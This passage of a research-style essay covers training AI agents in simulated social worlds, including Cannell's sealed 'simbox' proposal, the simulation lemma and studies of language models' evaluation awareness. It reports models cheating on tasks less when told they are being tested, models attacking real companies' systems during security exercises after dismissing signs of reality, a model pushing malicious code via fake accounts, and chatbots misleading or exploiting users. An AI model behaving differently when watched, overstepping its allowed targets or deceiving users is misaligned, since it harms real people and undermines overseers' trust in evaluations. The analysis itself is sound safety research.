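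Simulated peers might instead supply the missing signal by resenting bad treatment and rewarding good treatment. Whether this works depends on what determines their reactions. In BridgeWorld, the designer programmed the agents to praise every rescue, and the result was barely better than no learning.

Peers that pursue their own interests look more promising, because they punish whatever harms them and nobody has to write a list of wrongs for them. But Weis and colleagues' experiment suggests that such sanctions teach agents to consider only those who can impose them.

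Language models can also play the peers. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (2023), Liu and colleagues had simulated agents draft answers to questions, receive ratings and criticism from others, and revise their drafts. They then trained a model on the records. More recently, Naous and colleagues used simulated users' private reactions, and other work has used simulated users' emotional responses. These peers can object to things their designers did not foresee, because they draw on a great deal of human writing. They also pass on human weaknesses, such as the wish for absolution that made the model in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* more lenient.

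Fitting the simulated peers to records of how real people react would make their feedback more like what a child gets, as it did for the virtual players in the allocation games. But the simulated peers would also copy people's mistakes about what to punish and approve. Real groups often turn on a member who reports a colleague's fraud, and children learn prejudice from their friends' approval.

An experiment could at least separate a moral disposition from fear of sanctions. Designers would train an agent among peers who can punish it, then switch off the reward and introduce newcomers who visibly cannot punish it. Tennant and colleagues' random opponent comes close, but their model had no information beforehand showing that this opponent would not retaliate. If the agent treated the newcomers as well as it had treated its peers, it would have learned more than caution from the sanctions.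 The experimenters would still have to judge whether the peers had punished the right things.

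## Raising altruistic agents in sealed simulated worlds

In a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, "LOVE in a simbox is all you need", the engineer Jacob Cannell proposed a final test for artificial agents, which is how they behave once they have complete power over their neighbours and no longer need to fear punishment from them. LOVE stands for learning others' values or empowerment, and a simbox is a simulation sandbox, a simulated world sealed off from the real one. Agents with roughly human intelligence would grow up in these worlds, and researchers would keep the designs whose agents remained altruistic after gaining power.

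### How the agents would grow up

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure, in which a language model describes the scene and the agents type what they do and say. Later ones would resemble the building game Minecraft, and eventually they would be whole fantasy worlds. Magic would replace advanced technology, so agents would still have hard puzzles to solve and dangerous powers to acquire, but no reason to think of computers.

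Each agent would begin by pursuing its own empowerment, which roughly means its ability to influence what happens next. Cannell thinks that no mind learns much without such a drive. In one standard definition, empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about the situation that follows:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the situation that results, and I is their mutual information, measured in bits. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of situations the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can bring about four situations has 2 bits of empowerment, and a prisoner with a key who can bring about 64 situations has 6 bits.

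As it grew up, the agent would learn to predict other people, and therefore to represent what they want. Cannell would then connect this knowledge to the agent's own motivation. He gives no formula, but the idea comes to something like this:

U = (1 − α)E₀ + α Σ wⱼEⱼ

U is what the agent tries to increase, E₀ is its own empowerment, and Eⱼ is its estimate of person j's empowerment, with weight wⱼ. α rises from 0 to 1 as the agent matures. OpenAI Five's "team spirit" parameter worked similarly, but only for teammates. An agent that becomes altruistic too early may never learn enough to be useful, while one that becomes altruistic too late may already be powerful and selfish.

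The most speculative step is finding which parts of a large, changing network represent other people's interests. Cannell would copy a method he thinks brains use. A crude inborn detector, such as a baby's for faces, helps locate the better one that develops later. Researchers have trained agents to increase others' empowerment in simple environments, but those agents did not need this step.

Panels of people would watch from outside and score the agents' altruism. The agents would never see the scores, so they could not learn to please the judges. In the final test, the most successful agent would choose between giving up its own life to revive and empower everyone else, and keeping permanent power at their expense. At the end, Cannell would copy the losers, including the dead, out of the simulation, show them the worlds that different winners had made, and ask which one they would rather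 live in.

### Selecting designs

Agents in a simbox would normally spend their whole lives there. The judges would mainly evaluate the agents' design, meaning the structure of the network, the way it learns and the kind of upbringing it needs. For most agents, only a score would leave the simulation. Developers would then train a new agent with the winning design in the real world, and it would have no memories of the simulation. Cannell allows exceptions for especially promising agents that seem safe.

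The proposal therefore depends less on compressed experience than the other cases do. It is like testing a method of upbringing on one group of children and then using it to raise a different child. But a simulated childhood still has to be long enough to show how the agent turns out, and Cannell is more cautious about computing speed than the phrase "centuries of practice in days" suggests.

His reason is memory. He estimates that a mind the size of a human brain would need about 10 terabytes of storage, and that in 2022 a leading graphics processor could fetch about one terabyte a second. Suppose that a thousand processors share one mind and must read all of it for each step of thought:

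10 terabytes ÷ (1,000 × 1 terabyte per second) = 0.01 seconds

That allows a hundred steps a second, Cannell's rough figure for the brain. The simulated mind would run at about human speed, so a twenty-year childhood would take about twenty years. But the same processors could do roughly a thousand calculations for each byte they fetched, so they could use each piece of the mind for many agents at once. Cannell therefore expects a thousand processors to run 100 to 1,000 agents in real time or somewhat faster, provided the agents share most of their memories and skills.

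These estimates are rough, and language models already write faster than people talk. But a single leading model is still hard to speed up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price.

Cannell would get around the limit by putting 100 copies of an agent in 100 worlds and letting them pool what they learn. The agent would then learn almost 100 times faster, but no single copy would reach adulthood any sooner, because the speed-up comes from running the copies in parallel.

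### From the simulated village to the real world

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, strongly favours testing agents in sandboxes before release but doubts that this is enough. He worries that the same starting code could produce a well-behaved agent in the sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world. Cannell replies that this is the familiar problem of distributional shift, and that developers should address it by testing each design in a very wide range of worlds. He thinks altruism should carry over better than most skills, because learning to serve whoever one meets does not depend on the details of the first world.

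The results with the robotic hand and with varied kitchens in Overcooked give this reply some support, but only for the kinds of variation designers think to include. Cannell's procedure also adds another shift. The released agent would grow up among real people and presumably read what they have written, whereas the judges would have approved its design after seeing how it develops under a different upbringing.

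Byrnes also asked whether real people would take part. An agent raised without them would first meet humans after release, but including people would mean having to keep them safe. Cannell answered that people might help in the early stages but were not essential, because the agents should learn to serve any kind of being. Anthropic faced a smaller version of this problem when it tested whether a model could run an influence campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

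Byrnes also doubts that recognising other agents and empowering them are simple, universal principles. He says a simple animatronic robot looks alive to him, but an AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be making a mistake. Cannell accepts that human sympathy often extends too far, and takes this as a sign of how general the underlying mechanism is. That seems right about people, but an AI with the same fault and far more power could waste a great deal of resources on things that only look alive.

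Empowerment is also an imperfect substitute for what people want. A woman who moves home to look after her sick father gives up many options, and an agent that maximised her options would try to talk her out of it. In *Blog post review*, Peter McCluskey is willing to believe that empowerment accounts for more than 95 per cent of human activity, but he does not accept that an AI that maximised his empowerment would therefore help him.

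McCluskey likes the simbox more than the rest of the proposal. His main worry is that nobody will have enough computing power to simulate a realistic enough world. He suggests that a small village may be enough to expose many kinds of psychopathy, but that it would take a larger society to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. And the instincts that steer people towards altruism may have taken half a billion years to evolve, so finding substitutes by trial and error could require an enormous number of worlds.

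Cannell replied that simulating minds takes most of the computing power, and that efficient training already involves running many of them together. He added that simple background characters could make the population look larger, as they do in games. McCluskey remained sceptical. A reader of his review argued that computing is the smaller problem, because the test needs humanlike inhabitants and nobody knows how to make them without copying real human minds.

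Language models have weakened that last objection since 2022, because they can play characters who talk much like people, though evidence from simulated customers shows that they still fall well short of real people. A villager played by a language model might also accidentally reveal that the sealed world is a simulation, because the model draws on text about computers, simulations and AI. Training the villagers only on writing from before computers would reduce that risk, but would probably make them less realistic.

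### Why the agents must not expect judgement

Cannell worries less about agents escaping from the simulation than about them coming to believe in a last judgement. An agent that expects a reward after death for good conduct has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges can no longer tell whether it is altruistic.

Even a small suspicion could spoil the test. Suppose that a selfish agent can gain g by betraying its neighbours, and thinks there is a probability q that someone will reward it with B for treating them well. It will treat them well if

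qB > g

If the reward is worth a thousand times as much as the betrayal, a suspicion of just over one in a thousand is enough. Promises of eternal life have the same structure.

Running more worlds would filter out selfish agents that pass by luck, but not necessarily those that pass because they suspect a test. Suppose that 10 designs in 1,000 are altruistic and always pass, and that 5 per cent of the other 990 also pass. About 50 selfish designs then pass along with the 10 altruistic ones. If the selfish designs passed by luck, only two or three of them would pass in a second world, and most of the remaining designs would be altruistic. If they passed because they suspected a test, all 50 would probably pass in every later world too, because every copy of a design would share that suspicion.

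Cannell would therefore design the inhabitants' beliefs as well as their world. Agents would grow up without the concept of computation and, ideally, without any religion in which a god rewards kindness. He thinks avoiding such religions would be difficult because religions of judgement arose so often in human history, though Greek philosophy and Confucianism give him some hope. Failing that, the gods could judge people by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism. McCluskey thinks this worry goes too far, partly because he doubts that religions of judgement would arise in a simulation of feasible size.

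### Models that have read about tests

Unlike Cannell's villagers, today's language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including science fiction about simulated worlds and papers on how to test AI. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reviews early evidence that models detect the same signs of artificiality as people do, such as testing jargon, a tool for submitting answers or an oddly formal conversation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined one family of models at successive stages of training. They found that the models' internal distinction between tests and real conversations was present before any assistant training and became clearer afterwards.

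Models' outputs rarely mention being tested. Heidari and colleagues gave six open models 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, three times each, and used another language model to check the answers for signs of test awareness. It found signs in 0.2 to 6.1 per cent of the answers, mostly weak or ambiguous. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports similar rates for the reasoning that models write before they answer. In 11 of 15 models, fewer than 5 per cent of the reasoning texts treated the task as a test under every condition. Rates differ between models, however. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that outputs from its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than those from earlier models.

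Researchers find more signs of awareness in a network's internal activity than in what the model says. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, a simple classifier that read this activity could separate test questions from real users' messages better than chance in all six models. That result comes from the best layer of each network, which is a generous standard, and the classifier's scores for individual questions had little to do with whether the model mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of an Anthropic assessment from April 2026, reports that internal activity clearly suggested awareness in 6.8 per cent of conversation turns. The model also put it into words in only 0.3 per cent of all turns, so a judge who relied on what the model said would have missed more than nine in ten of these cases.

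Anthropic's later assessments measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum user cheema (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 privately treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

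The forum user peralice (2026) measured the change in conduct directly in a small experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Models were given a programming task in which they could cheat, with or without a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The work took only a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, but a fall of 27 points is hard to dismiss. Fable 5.2 had cheated in only about 10 per cent of attempts across peralice's whole benchmark, and this apparent honesty may partly have been due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

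Other studies have found less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which artificially raising or lowering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites evidence that models which mention being tested often behave more safely, and that learning about evaluations during training may make a model safer even when it doesn't mention being tested. In one safety test, Claude Mythos 5 behaved badly and newer models behaved better. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagreed about whether better training or awareness of the test explained the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

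Keeping a current language model as ignorant as Cannell's agents would mean removing much of what makes it capable. Anthropic aims for a model that may suspect a test but behaves the same either way, a goal it states explicitly in its constitution for Claude. This goal is more realistic and in one respect better, because an agent that is good only while ignorant could change when it learns the truth. But it is also harder to verify, because researchers have to convince the model that nobody is testing it to check that it behaves equally well when it believes this. If it sees through the deception, they learn no more than Cannell's judges.

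### Mistaking reality for a simulation

An agent can also mistake the real world for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Some noticed signs that their surroundings were real but explained those signs away.

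Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task history, those copies were much more likely to recognise it as real. During the incident, the model had a task to finish, and calling the world a simulation let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also found the models reckless, meaning that they pursued the task even where doing so could cause harm.

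Believing they were in a simulation does not fully explain the models' behaviour. One model recognised that its target was a real company but went ahead because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Another eventually realised its surroundings were real and stopped at once, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

Anthropic looked for a cause of such behaviour in its training and found no single one, so the evidence does not support blaming it on simulated tasks alone, where a reset erases every mistake. Biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and adding more training environments aimed at good conduct reduced it. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after saying that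 the situation was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring what they would do in the real world.

The error matters for moral experience because it gives an agent an excuse that people rarely have. A person who wants to ignore someone's distress can't easily persuade himself that the sufferer is a computer program, while an agent that has met millions of simulated people would often be right to think so. But being fairly sure isn't a good enough excuse. An agent that is 95 per cent certain of being in a simulation should still refuse an act that would do a real person a hundred times as much harm as it brings benefit, since the expected harm is five times the benefit.

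Cannell's agents would avoid this mistake while growing up because they would not know that worlds can be simulated. The released agent would lose that protection as soon as it read about simulations, and it might even read about simboxes.

### Whether the simulated people can be harmed

The agent's excuse depends on the belief that nobody in a simulation can be hurt. If the belief is true, simulated people may be poor teachers of compassion, and if it is false, the designers have a moral problem of their own. The dilemma has four premises:

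1. An agent can learn to care about others only by dealing with beings that can truly be harmed.
2. In a sealed world, those beings would have to be simulated.
3. Raising and selecting agents would require very many of them, and some would suffer badly.
4. It is wrong to create beings in large numbers for a purpose that involves such suffering.

If all four are true, nobody can rightly teach an agent to care in this way.

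The first premise is doubtful as it stands. Medical students practise breaking bad news to actors who are not ill, and they learn something about tact and perhaps sympathy. Training also changes a policy through the reactions it receives, and a convincing imitation of grief changes it in the same way as real grief. But an agent that can tell the difference may learn that tears on some faces mean nothing, and may then wrongly assume the same about a real person. A weaker premise therefore seems more plausible: the agent must be unable to tell that the others cannot be harmed.

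That weaker premise does not require anybody to suffer, but it makes the second harder to avoid. The more closely a simulated villager must resemble someone who can be hurt, the harder it is for the designers to be sure that it can't be hurt. They could perhaps use simple puppets for most of the village, but not for the agents under test, which Cannell wants to be brainlike, as intelligent as humans, and convinced that they are living real lives. If any artificial being can be harmed, those agents are strong candidates.

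Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether simulated agents can feel pain. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon matter morally, and that companies should prepare for it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a simulated mind might not feel pain, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The philosopher Jonathan Birch warns against trusting appearances. He argues that a chatbot's character can seem conscious merely because the model is good at playing roles, while a real form of consciousness in AI might be very unlike the human kind. A simbox villager's screams or silence would therefore be weak evidence about whether it is in pain.

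Asking the agents would not settle the matter either. In Anthropic's interviews, Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms. According to the system card, its most frequent concern was that its answers might be positive only because of its training.

The third premise follows from the method. Designers run many worlds because they expect most designs to fail, and when a design fails a test of altruism, somebody in its world is harmed. The simulated hunter-gatherers who robbed and fought one another numbered only eight at a time, but suppose a project raised a million agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of being able to suffer. The expected number able to suffer would be 10,000, though the agents are presumably alike in this respect, so it is likelier that either all of them or none could.

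Nick Bostrom calls this wrong "mind crime". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that creates vast numbers of conscious simulated people to study human psychology and destroys them afterward, much as scientists kill laboratory rats. His AI does this for its own purposes, but the harm to the simulated people would be the same if human researchers ran the experiment to make AI safe.

Cannell takes the problem seriously. He suggests that designers could prevent or fake pain, at least to some extent, and that they could store every agent that might matter morally and revive it later. At the prices he quotes, storage would cost about $100 a year for each mind before compression, and he expects that running one will eventually take about $10 of electricity a year. More generally, he thinks people should treat simulated agents as they would want to be treated if they were simulated,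 though he weighs this against the danger of losing control to a selfish AI.

These measures would help, but they don't remove the difficulty. A stored agent has still lived through whatever happened to it, and nobody asked for its consent. Faking an agent's pain protects it, but an agent that has never suffered may not understand what it is sparing others, and sacrificing its own life may mean less to it than to a person.

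The fourth premise is too strong if it condemns creating any life that includes suffering, because parents knowingly have children who will suffer. But most parents expect their child's life to be good on the whole, and they don't have the child to find out whether somebody will mistreat it. A simbox could come closer to that standard if most of its inhabitants led good lives and the designers stopped a world as soon as a winner began to abuse its power. The designers would learn less about how far the abuse would have gone, but would already know enough to reject the design.

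## What the cases share and where they differ

Designers had to decide what to reward in all ten cases, and who would play the other people in nine of them. The table lists those choices and whether what the agents learned still worked with real people.

| Case | Who plays the others | Human data in training | Source of reward | One episode | Held with real people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | Copies, old and new | None | Winning, plus points for gold, kills and so on | About 45 minutes | Yes, as opponents |
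| Robotic hand | Nobody | None | Turning the object to its target | Up to 50 targets | No people involved; partly, on the real hand |
| Traffic | Mostly copies | None to 30 hours of driving | Arriving, minus penalties | 9 seconds to 6 minutes | Not tested |
| Overcooked | Copies, varied partners or models of people | None, or a few dozen games | Shared points for soup | One short game | Yes with varied partners, poorly with copies alone |
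| Diplomacy | Copies, some pulled towards human play | None, or tens of thousands of games | Share of the final score | One game | Yes with human data, poorly without |
| Allocation rules | Models fitted to human play | Hundreds or thousands of games | Simulated votes or group results | 10 to 40 rounds | Yes, in the same games |
| Simulated users | Language models | None, or about 269,000 conversations | Mostly judges' scores | Up to 5 exchanges | Yes with a fitted simulator, unevenly with role-players |
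| Exploited partners | Simulated users, buyers or fixed opponents | Little or none | Ratings, votes or wins | One message to one game | Rarely tested; people did prefer the trained sales pitches |
| Moral rewards | Simple programs or other learners | Little | Formulas or a judge | 5 to 10,000 rounds | Not tested |
| Sealed worlds | Other simulated agents | Undecided | The agent's own power, later other people's | A whole life | Never built |

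Training with copies of itself was enough for the Dota agent, which played against people in a game only one side could win. In the other cases that researchers tested with people, success usually depended on human data or deliberately varied training partners. Much of this pattern follows from how errors in a simulator accumulate.

### Errors that more episodes do not remove

Suppose designers want to know how well a finished policy will do with real people. They run N simulated episodes and average the returns. Their error has two parts:

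estimate − real value = (estimate − simulated value) + (simulated value − real value)

The first part is sampling error, which is typically about σ/√N, where σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the return from one episode and N is the number of episodes. The second part is simulator error, which does not depend on N. If σ is 20 points and the simulator overstates the policy's return by 3, the sampling error is about 2 points after 100 episodes, 0.2 after 10,000 and 0.02 after a million. The simulator error stays at 3 points and is the larger of the two from about the 45th episode on.

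Learning a good policy takes far more episodes than measuring one. But whichever policy the learner finds, its simulated value still differs from its real value by the simulator error.

A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large that error can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for a fixed policy and a fixed number of steps, H. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the simulator gets them right. At each step it may put a share e of the probability in the wrong place. For example, if a neighbour would really forgive a late payment 70 per cent of the time and the simulator has him forgive it 71 per cent of the time, e is 0.01. Then

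|V − V̂| ≤ e × H(H − 1)/2

where V is the policy's real value and V̂ its simulated value. A mistake at the first step can spoil at most the H − 1 rewards that come after it, a mistake at the second step can spoil H − 2, and so on, and these numbers add up to H(H − 1)/2. With e at 0.01:

10 steps: 0.01 × 10 × 9 / 2 = 0.45, out of a possible 10

100 steps: 0.01 × 100 × 99 / 2 = 49.5, out of a possible 100

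So an error rate that hardly matters over ten steps could make the estimate almost worthless over a hundred. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent result for discounted rewards, where the error grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent consider consequences ten times as far ahead, but it also multiplies the possible error by about a hundred.

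This is a worst case. It assumes that every mistake costs all the reward still to come and that no two mistakes cancel out. Over long periods the formula is also too pessimistic, because it lets the simulator spoil the same future twice. Lobel and Parr correct for this and get a limit that some pairs of worlds actually reach:

H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e

For e = 0.01 this gives 0.44 over ten steps and 36.6 over a hundred. A simulator could reach these figures when modelling a friendship. Suppose a real friendship is worth 1 point a week and has a 1 per cent chance each week of ending for good. Over 100 weeks, a simulator that leaves out break-ups predicts 100 good weeks, while real friendships average about 63.

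### Why training finds the errors

The lemma assumes a fixed policy, but training selects the policy by its simulated value. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one step that a learner can return to repeatedly. Suppose a simulated neighbour responds realistically to 99 requests in 100, but agrees to any request that mentions his late wife. An untrained agent would seldom mention her, so the simulator would do well in an ordinary test, but an agent trained in it would learn to mention her every time.

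*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) has a version of the lemma that fits this example. It weights each error by how often the policy reaches that situation in the simulator. As the agent learns to mention the wife, the weighted error rises from about 1 per cent towards 100 per cent, although the simulator stays the same. Lobel and Parr add that the policy that looks best in the simulator can fall short of the best one by up to twice the limit, since the simulator may score the first too high and the second too low.

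Dann and colleagues address this problem with two programs. One looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. On simulated control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs real data about whatever the policy the first program finds does. Collecting such data is acceptable for a robot arm, but in the neighbour case it would mean trying the trick on real widowers.

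By their standard, a simulator is perfect if every policy earns the same reward in it as in the original environment. It can leave out the static on a background television, which is sensible engineering. But if the reward doesn't depend on whether a neighbour is humiliated, a simulator in which nobody can be humiliated is also perfect. Whether a simulator has the realism that moral learning needs therefore depends on the reward.

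Suh and colleagues saw something like the growth of errors with length in their simulated conversations. When they tested assistants on the simulator fitted to real users, scores fell in later turns. They fell more steeply for an assistant trained with a role-player, which had never given it replies as awkward as the simulator's. As one precaution, they suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and running them for only a few turns. This keeps H small but leaves out anything that takes longer to happen.

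### Kind and wicked learning environments

According to the lemma, small errors in the reward matter much less than errors in predicting what happens next. If the reward is off by 0.01 per step, the total over a hundred steps is off by at most 1 point. In moral learning, though, the reward errors may be large, as when a well-hidden lie gets the highest possible reward instead of the lowest.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrated this kind of problem with the story of a New York hospital doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for recognising typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues with his fingers and predicted the disease. He was always right because he was infecting them, and each new case made him more confident. Hogarth called a learning environment wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and kind when feedback is accurate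 and plentiful and connects results to the acts that caused them.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, restate the difference by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they use what they have learned. In a kind environment, the two match, apart from random noise. They give the example of a manager who judges a recruitment test by how well the people she hired turned out. She never sees how the people she rejected would have done, so her experience is missing the cases she needs. When a mismatch is systematic like this, they write, "observing larger samples might not help".

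On this definition, a simulator can seem kind because its feedback is immediate and plentiful, yet be wicked because the simulated people don't respond as real ones would. The assistant trained with a basic role-player got better scores from its judges but did not improve with people. A simulator can also be kinder than life, because it can reveal what people normally never find out. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who watched simulated outcomes one after another became quite accurate at probability problems that most people get wrong.

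Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agree that experience produces real skill only if the learner's surroundings contain reliable cues and the learner gets long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Firefighters, nurses and poker players can meet these conditions, even though luck decides many poker hands, but people who forecast political events many years ahead do not. Kahneman and Klein also observe that expertise is usually patchy. A psychotherapist may get ample feedback on how a session is going, but her feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and success in sessions can make her overconfident about those judgements. An assistant trained on conversations of five exchanges is in much the same position.

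A game of Dota has a winner within the hour, but the consequences of a betrayal can take years to appear and be hard to trace to their cause. A man might pass his business partner's secret to a rival and profit at once. Six years later the partner, who now works at a bank, might turn down the man's loan application without giving a reason. The man might then blame the bank, not realizing that the refusal came from his betrayal.

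Delay alone is not the obstacle for a machine. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game, and a person making ten decisions a day would make about 22,000 in six years. But Dota's software computes exactly what follows from each decision, so e is zero as far as the rules are concerned, and a long game does no harm. Nobody has a program that computes exactly how the partner would respond, and he may never explain himself.

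But some delayed consequences are easy to bring forward. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on products whose details only the chatbot could see. Each shopper's real benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the feature they needed. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on those ratings raised them, but the real benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two products had a screen resolution that neither had.

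The researchers then simulated the purchase and showed the shopper how it had turned out before asking for a rating. Ratings and real benefit now rose together, and a study with human participants also favoured the chatbot trained this way. The method worked because the shopper no longer had to guess the outcome, so the chatbot could not raise its rating by making that guess more optimistic. But the simulation could find the outcome by looking up a product's features in a table, and no such table exists for what a betrayed partner will do.

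### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of events in one simulated life that can each affect the next, so adding copies does not increase it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their anchored drivers in nine-second scenes, so the 63 years of practice consisted of more than 220 million separate drives. Drives of that length are enough for learning to merge, because a merge is over in nine seconds.

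A promise takes longer to simulate because the same two people have to be there when it is made and when it falls due, and something in between has to make it inconvenient to keep. Reputation also requires third parties who hear about the broken promise and treat the agent differently. Regret requires an agent that still remembers its choice when the consequences arrive. Copies that start with the promise already broken can practise dealing with the consequences, but only of a choice the designers wrote for them.

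*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested language models on longer histories. Two characters met in 40 scenes, with private goals in each, and remembered the earlier ones. Some scenes depended on others. For instance, a character who had already given money to one charity might be harder to persuade the next time. The models, including GPT-4o, became less believable and less successful as the scenes went on, while people did consistently well. The models improved when given a short summary of each scene instead of the full text, but they still fell well short of people in scenes designed to require knowledge of the past. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones would probably do better. The experiment also did not train the models, and many of its scenes were unrelated, so a promise made in one might never come up again.

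An obvious reply is that most of life is uneventful, and that a simulator can skip from the promise to the day it falls due. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to do this, which Lobel and Parr also analyse. Instead of predicting the next step, the simulator predicts where a whole stretch of behaviour will end, how long it will take, and how much reward will build up along the way. This shortens the chain of predictions. Take five years, or 260 weeks, worth up to 1 point each, and suppose the simulator gets the total for each stretch right:

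| How the simulator moves | Error per move | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 260 weekly steps | 1% | 167 points |
| 5 yearly jumps | 1% | 5 points |

The second row assumes that the simulator can predict a year ahead as reliably as a week ahead. If it has to build each jump from 52 weekly predictions, the error per jump can reach 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent, and the advantage disappears. A reliable year-long jump therefore requires direct evidence of how people's relationships stand a year after a given act. Researchers can get this only by following people for years, and even then they can't easily tell what the act changed from what would have happened anyway.

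The simulator also needs a test for which years are safe to skip. If a man doesn't telephone his brother for a year, a log of events won't record the silence, though it may have been what mattered most to the brother that year. After a jump, the simulator has to update what everyone remembers, who has talked to whom, and who no longer expects a call.

### Is realism the bottleneck?

A common claim is that this kind of training is limited by realism rather than computing power. Designers can check this by adding computing power and tracking two scores, one in the simulator and one with real people. If both keep rising, computing power was the limit. If only the simulated score rises, the problem is in the simulator or its judges. If both rise but the agent still treats people badly, the designers are rewarding the wrong thing.

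The claim holds best where an agent has to fit in with people's habits. More self-play would not have taught the agents in Diplomacy or the ultimatum game what people resent, and a larger role-playing simulator did not clearly improve the assistant that trained with it. But larger simulators did help when they were fitted to human data, so more computing became useful once that data was available.

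Realism also takes more than resembling real people. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers entirely among recorded humans, in one sense the most lifelike partners available. These drivers did very well among recordings, but when they met copies of themselves, they had more collisions than the self-play drivers, probably because recorded cars never react.

Scale alone was sufficient in the two-sided contests, Dota and two-player Diplomacy, and scale with a detailed reward greatly improved the driving of Gigaflow's cars. Computing had been a limit in driving. Cornelisse and colleagues say a slow simulator held back an earlier attempt at anchored self-play, which completed 140 million steps in five days, less than a hundredth of their own total.

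Computing power could become a limit again if designers lengthen the episodes. At the pace of Suh and colleagues' training, one machine could simulate 320 lives of 500 conversations each in about five days, ignoring the extra computation that longer memories would need. In those five days, a lesson that appears only at the end of a life would be taught just 320 times.

In several cases the limit was the reward, rather than the simulation's realism or the amount of computing. The Tartu car ignored priority at junctions because its reward didn't take priority into account, and larger networks made little difference. Tennant and colleagues' models needed only hours' worth of play to learn whatever their formulas rewarded. The assistant that learned to pick out gullible users was rewarded for doing so, and more lifelike users would not have prevented it.
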